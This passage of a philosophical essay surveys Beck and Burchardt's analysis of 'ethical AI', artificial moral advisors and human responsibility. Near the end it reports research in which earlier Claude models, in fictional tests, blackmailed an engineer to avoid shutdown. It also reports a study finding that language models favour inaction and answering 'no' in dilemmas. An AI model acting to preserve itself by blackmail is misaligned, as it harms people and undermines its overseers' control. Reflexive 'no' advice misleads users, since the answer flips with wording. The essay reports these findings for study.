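The chapter appeared in a volume on technology and responsibility that Beck and Kühler edited. The volume has two parts, "Responsibility in Action" and "Responsibility for Actions". Beck and Kühler start from the idea that technology both widens and threatens responsibility. Genome editing could turn a child's inherited disease from a matter of fate into something parents or doctors are responsible for. A neuroprosthesis, by contrast, may lead people to hold the device responsible for what its wearer does.

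In *Technological Moral Luck*, Kühler (2020) writes about drivers who blindly follow a navigation system and then say the decision wasn't really theirs. If they have lost a morally relevant kind of control and others still hold them responsible, their blame depends partly on luck. Kühler asks about responsibility for particular decisions, whereas Beck asks whether people remain the kind of agents who take responsibility at all.

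Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, start from a different idea of responsibility. On the traditional concept, somebody is responsible for something, to an authority and towards an affected person, according to certain norms. A thief, for example, is responsible for stealing a book, to a judge and towards the book's owner, according to the criminal code. This kind of responsibility requires the ability to communicate, act autonomously and judge, which people can have to different degrees. Coeckelbergh and Loh think this concept no longer works when algorithms and machines take part in decisions, as in a self-driving car, and nobody involved clearly fits the description.

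They propose to begin an account of responsibility with the one who needs an answer. Emmanuel Levinas held that another person's face makes a demand on me before I have reasoned about my abilities or duties. They take from Bruno Latour the idea that this "other" need not be human, so people may also have to answer to animals or things. They present this as an approach to explore and admit that it is unclear how it would work for global problems, where nobody meets face to face.

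On this view, a driver must still answer to a cyclist she hits, however dependent she has become on her navigation system. This usefully corrects Beck, because infantilisation could otherwise become an excuse. But a four-year-old who hurts a playmate also has someone to answer to, and adults don't blame him as they would blame one another. The difference lies in the abilities Beck describes, so Coeckelbergh and Loh still need those abilities to explain how much a person can be expected to answer for.

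## What does she think "ethical AI" can mean?

In 2020, Beck and Aljoscha Burchardt wrote an essay about the phrase "ethical AI" for a booklet by Ammon and colleagues. Politicians, companies and scientists were all using the phrase at the time. Beck and Burchardt argue that it has at least three meanings, and they worry that people who don't specify which one they mean may come to believe that machines can take over human responsibility.

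### Ethics and morality

Beck and Burchardt use "morality" for a community's norms, rules and customs, apart from the laws that a state enforces with penalties, and "ethics" for the discipline that studies and evaluates morality. Someone who keeps a promise acts morally, while a philosopher who asks why promises are binding is doing ethics. Beck and Burchardt also mention a rival usage, which likewise puts the two words on different levels. In that usage, morality covers norms meant to hold for everyone at all times, and ethics is advice to a particular person or community on living well.

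Most people ignore the distinction and call behaviour "unethical" when they mean "immoral". Beck and Burchardt suspect that German academics picked up this habit from English, where "moral" and "ethical" can be synonyms.

By their definitions, "ethical AI" is at least ambiguous and perhaps a category mistake, a description applied to the wrong kind of thing. AI is a field of computer science and a collection of technologies, whereas ethics is a form of reflection. In this sense, calling an AI system ethical is like calling a whale zoological because zoology studies whales.

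The charge of a category mistake is the weaker of the two, because adjectives often have several senses. "Ethical" can refer to moral philosophy, but in "ethical investment" it means meeting moral standards. The ambiguity matters more. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission wrote that AI must be ethical and thereby guarantee compliance with ethical principles. Beck and Burchardt reply that no AI could guarantee this unless it manipulated people until they could no longer choose otherwise. They have in mind the "God Machine", a thought experiment by Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson about a computer that changes people's intentions when they are about to do something seriously wrong. The expert group may have meant only that an AI system should itself follow the principles, which demands less but is still hard to guarantee.

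Whether a machine could be *moral* is a separate question. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient is owed moral consideration. A newborn is a patient but not yet an agent. Beck and Burchardt note that philosophers disagree about whether machines can be either, and leave the question open.

### AI for good ends

People may call AI ethical because they want to use it for morally good ends, such as justice, health or safety. Advocates of hiring algorithms, for example, expected software to judge job applicants with less prejudice than human recruiters. Beck and Burchardt say this hope proved deceptive, and quote a 2016 review by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues: "Algorithms inevitably make biased decisions".

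One reason is that a hiring algorithm usually learns from a company's past decisions. If the company mostly hired men, the algorithm may learn to prefer applicants who resemble them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had dropped an experimental tool of this kind after its engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

But recruiters are biased too, so an employer needs to know which bias is worse and which is easier to correct. An auditor can test an algorithm on thousands of invented CVs, which is hardly possible with a recruiter. However, if many employers buy the same algorithm, it may reject the same person at all of them.

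Beck and Burchardt's other examples include fitness trackers, face-recognition cameras meant to prevent crime, self-driving cars, and smart homes that call for help after a fall. This meaning of "ethical AI" has limits, because a system can serve a good end and still wrong people. The cameras, for example, may help the police catch a mugger, but they also record everyone on the way to a demonstration.

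### Ethics in the design process

"Ethical AI" can also mean that people think about ethics while they design, build and use a system. Beck and Burchardt support this with the common view in the philosophy of technology that technology is never just a neutral tool. Designers build values into it, usually without stating them. Ideally, they would make these values explicit and have them evaluated.

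Beck and Burchardt give the example of value sensitive design, a method that the American computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1990s. Designers work out whom a product will affect and which values are at stake, find out what those people think, and adjust the technology accordingly. Beck and Burchardt want designers to check whether the chosen values are well founded and whether the finished system protects those values. They also say that someone must be responsible if the system malfunctions or does harm.

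This is harder with AI than with a kettle. One company may write the learning algorithm, another may train a model on its own data, and a third may build the application years later, which can make it very hard to trace how a value got into the product. Some systems also keep learning after delivery, so designers can't finish the ethical work before people start using them.

Ammon illustrates this in her own essay for the booklet. She imagines a newspaper report from 2035 about a rescue robot that Berlin's fire brigade uses. The robot keeps training on what it encounters in the city, gets better at recognising light-skinned people, and increasingly overlooks people from ethnic minorities in burning buildings. None of its designers wanted this, and a test before delivery might not have revealed it. Ammon suggests monitoring what the robot learns, but she also asks whether a robot should replace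 firefighters at all, and whether the money would be better spent on buildings that don't catch fire.

### The artificial moral advisor

Finally, "ethical AI" can mean AI that helps people to think through moral decisions. The example here is a proposal by two Oxford philosophers, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. Their advisor would work roughly like this:

1. The user states her moral principles, or the software works them out by asking her about different situations.
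2. The software collects the facts that matter by those principles.
3. It compares her options and ranks them by how well they fit.
4. It recommends one, and she decides whether to follow the advice.

Someone who cares about animals, for instance, could ask for a nearby restaurant that serves no meat from factory farms. They could find this out themselves, but rarely have the time.

Giubilini and Savulescu model their proposed advisor on the "ideal observer", which the American philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. The ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor would start from the user's own values, so a Catholic and a utilitarian could get different advice on the same question. A panel of moral experts would set some basic limits so that the software wouldn't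 advise anyone to kill or steal.

Giubilini and Savulescu think people need such help because they are "suboptimal information processors, moral judges, and moral agents". People overlook facts, judge against their own principles, and fail to do what they judge to be right. For example, a committed egalitarian may still have racist intuitions.

Beck and Burchardt accept that this advisor would really do ethics, since it would weigh reasons for and against an action. They object that it seems necessary only to someone who already thinks people are inadequate moral agents because they can't calculate all the consequences of their actions or set their feelings aside. Under other ethical theories, people need different abilities to act well. In virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, good people have a kind of moral know-how. For example, they notice that a friend is embarrassed and change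 the subject. Beck and Burchardt think a virtue ethicist would have little use for the advisor.

Giubilini and Savulescu have a good reply. They measure people by the principles those people already hold, and almost everyone falls short of these sometimes. Wanting to know which eggs are really free-range doesn't make a person inadequate, since virtuous people need facts too. Giubilini and Savulescu also claim that the advisor would increase users' autonomy by helping them live by their own values. When its advice seemed wrong, users could reconsider their principles, their intuitions or both. For instance, if it told a utilitarian to give away half her income, she might decide to give a third or abandon utilitarianism.

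However, this reply works best when the advisor has to make few ethical judgements. Looking up how a farm keeps its hens is research, and few people would mind delegating it. But if a woman has to choose between caring for her father and taking a job abroad, her principles probably won't settle the matter, and the advisor would have to decide how much weight to give each of them. Beck and Burchardt want people to make that judgement themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu make their position harder to defend when they add that the advisor might ideally become a "persuader" and move users towards more objective moral codes, because it would then do more than apply the user's own values.

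Even good advice from AI may not make the people who follow it better. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks AI can more easily help people *act as if* they had a special form of intelligence than truly enhance their minds. The same could be true of virtue. A man who buys his wife flowers because his phone reminds him has done something kind, but he hasn't become more attentive.

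### Can people delegate responsibility?

Beck and Burchardt conclude that people should specify in each case what they mean by "ethical AI". They think it should go without saying that, whatever the term means, people can't hand over ethical or legal responsibility to technology. They add that machines don't do ethics outside thought experiments, and aren't suited to relieving people of moral reflection, decisions or actions.

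People may still try to shift responsibility onto a machine. A bank clerk can tell a customer that "the system" refused her loan, and may believe that this settles the matter. Beck and Burchardt argue that somebody still chose the system, set its threshold and decided that clerks may not overrule it. They don't explain how to divide the blame among these people, which is often the hardest part, especially when several companies built the system.

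### Moral advice from language models

The remark about thought experiments is out of date. Anyone can now ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a care home, and it will list considerations, compare them and recommend something. This at least looks like ethics as Beck and Burchardt define it. Researchers have also started building advisors like the one Giubilini and Savulescu imagined. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an approach that combines several language models.

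In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by a professional philosopher.

But convincing advice can be unreliable. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, also in 2025, gave several language models 22 realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 participants, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. A model with this bias might say "no" to someone who asks whether to stay in a job, and also to someone in the same situation who asks whether to leave. The researchers traced the biases to the extra training that turns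 a raw language model into a chatbot.

Giubilini and Savulescu promised an advisor that would always give the same advice on the same facts and principles. Most of these models failed that test, though newer ones may do better.

Beck and Burchardt could reply that a chatbot only produces text that resembles ethics, since it has nothing at stake and can't take responsibility for its advice. They would then have to explain why doing ethics requires either, which they don't do in the essay. But their conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on whether a chatbot does ethics. A priest or a hospital ethicist certainly does ethics, and a person who follows their advice is still responsible for what she does. The same is true of someone who follows a chatbot's advice, however good the chatbot is.

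The advisor's design can make this easier or harder to remember. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, some scholars want advisors to ask critical questions and encourage reflection instead of giving verdicts. Such an advisor would leave more of the thinking to the user, which would meet part of Beck and Burchardt's objection. It would also be less convenient, and many users may only want an answer.

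### Training a model's own conduct

Beck and Burchardt open their essay by asking whether people must now "program" machines to act morally, and warn against taking the question literally. AI companies have since begun to take it fairly literally. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its Claude models to behave better. In fictional tests, earlier models had sometimes done serious wrong to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

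The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. They got a similar result with a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This result depended on answers that fitted Anthropic's "constitution", a document about how Claude should think and act. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to match the constitution, the rate was 19%.

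This work partly fits the idea of ethics in the design process, because Anthropic's staff chose values, wrote them down and built them into a product. Beck and Burchardt could welcome the constitution for opening such values to criticism. The advice conversations resemble the artificial moral advisor, though here the advice served to improve the conduct of the AI that gave it.

The training was meant to make the system itself behave well, which neither description covers. A hiring algorithm can serve justice, and its designers can think about fairness, without anyone expecting the algorithm itself to behave morally. Beck and Burchardt's list therefore needs a fourth entry, for AI whose own conduct meets moral standards. In their terminology, "moral AI" would be the better name, since this entry concerns conduct rather than the study of conduct.

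They needn't accept that such a system is a moral agent. A well-trained guide dog also behaves reliably, and nobody blames it for its mistakes. Claude's case is less clear because it gives reasons, and training it on reasons changed what it did. But the reasons in these examples were explanations addressed to the user, and may not have produced the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model could give different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, which in a person would suggest that she hadn't made up her mind.

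In the same booklet, the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and the legal scholar Bertram Lomfeld defend a different view of such explanations. They point out that people also often decide by intuition and find their reasons afterwards, and that society accepts this as long as the reasons meet its standards. They propose treating machines the same way. If a self-driving car doesn't swerve to avoid a pedestrian, a second program could justify this by citing the danger a sudden manoeuvre poses to others. Benzmüller and Lomfeld hope that machines will eventually learn from this exchange of reasons, and Anthropic's results give that hope some support. However, a program that is good at finding acceptable reasons could also find them for bad decisions, so its explanations can't replace checks on what it does.

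Anthropic's results also support Beck and Burchardt's doubts about guarantees. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful action on its own. Anthropic therefore remains responsible for deciding where people may use Claude.

### Talk of AI and human self-understanding

Beck had doubts about the term "artificial intelligence" before she wrote about "ethical AI". In the abstract of her October 2018 talk at TU Berlin, *Some Philosophical Considerations Regarding “AI”* (Beck, 2018), she accepts that ethical guidelines for AI are a good thing, but says people must first determine what the guidelines are about. She calls the unqualified term "artificial intelligence" vague and therefore misleading.

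The "therefore" is too quick, since "vehicle" is also vague and lawmakers handle that by adding definitions to traffic law. The European Union did the same in its AI Act of 2024. But Beck is right that using one word for spam filters, chess programs and chatbots makes it easy to transfer hopes and fears about one to another.

In the subtitle of her chapter *Es „menschelt“ in der KI* (Beck 2023), Beck asks what talk of "artificial intelligence" implies for human self-understanding. This question is about a way of speaking, whereas her dissertation dealt with claims based on discoveries about the brain. Germans say *es menschelt* when human feelings or weaknesses show through. The chapter appears in *Homo technologicus*, a collection on images of the human being in the engineering sciences, edited by Liggieri and Tamborini.

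That way of speaking can lead people to describe machines in human terms, for example by saying that a program "learns" or "hallucinates", and then to expect too much of them. It can also lead people to describe themselves in terms that suit machines. When Giubilini and Savulescu call people "suboptimal information processors", they apply a standard by which a computer will usually win. Someone who accepts this standard has a reason to want an artificial advisor, but the standard leaves out much of what people value in one another, such as loyalty or tact. Beck and Burchardt made a similar objection in 2020, when they traced the apparent need for the advisor to a particular view of human beings.

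Such comparisons with computers can help people notice that they forget facts and miscalculate risks. They mislead when people treat the abilities they share with computers as the only important ones.

Beck has no known published position on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or on the risk of AI causing a catastrophe. In her essay with Burchardt, she is mainly concerned that people will misunderstand AI or rely on it too much. The essay includes no case like Anthropic's blackmail test, in which a system works against the people in charge of it.
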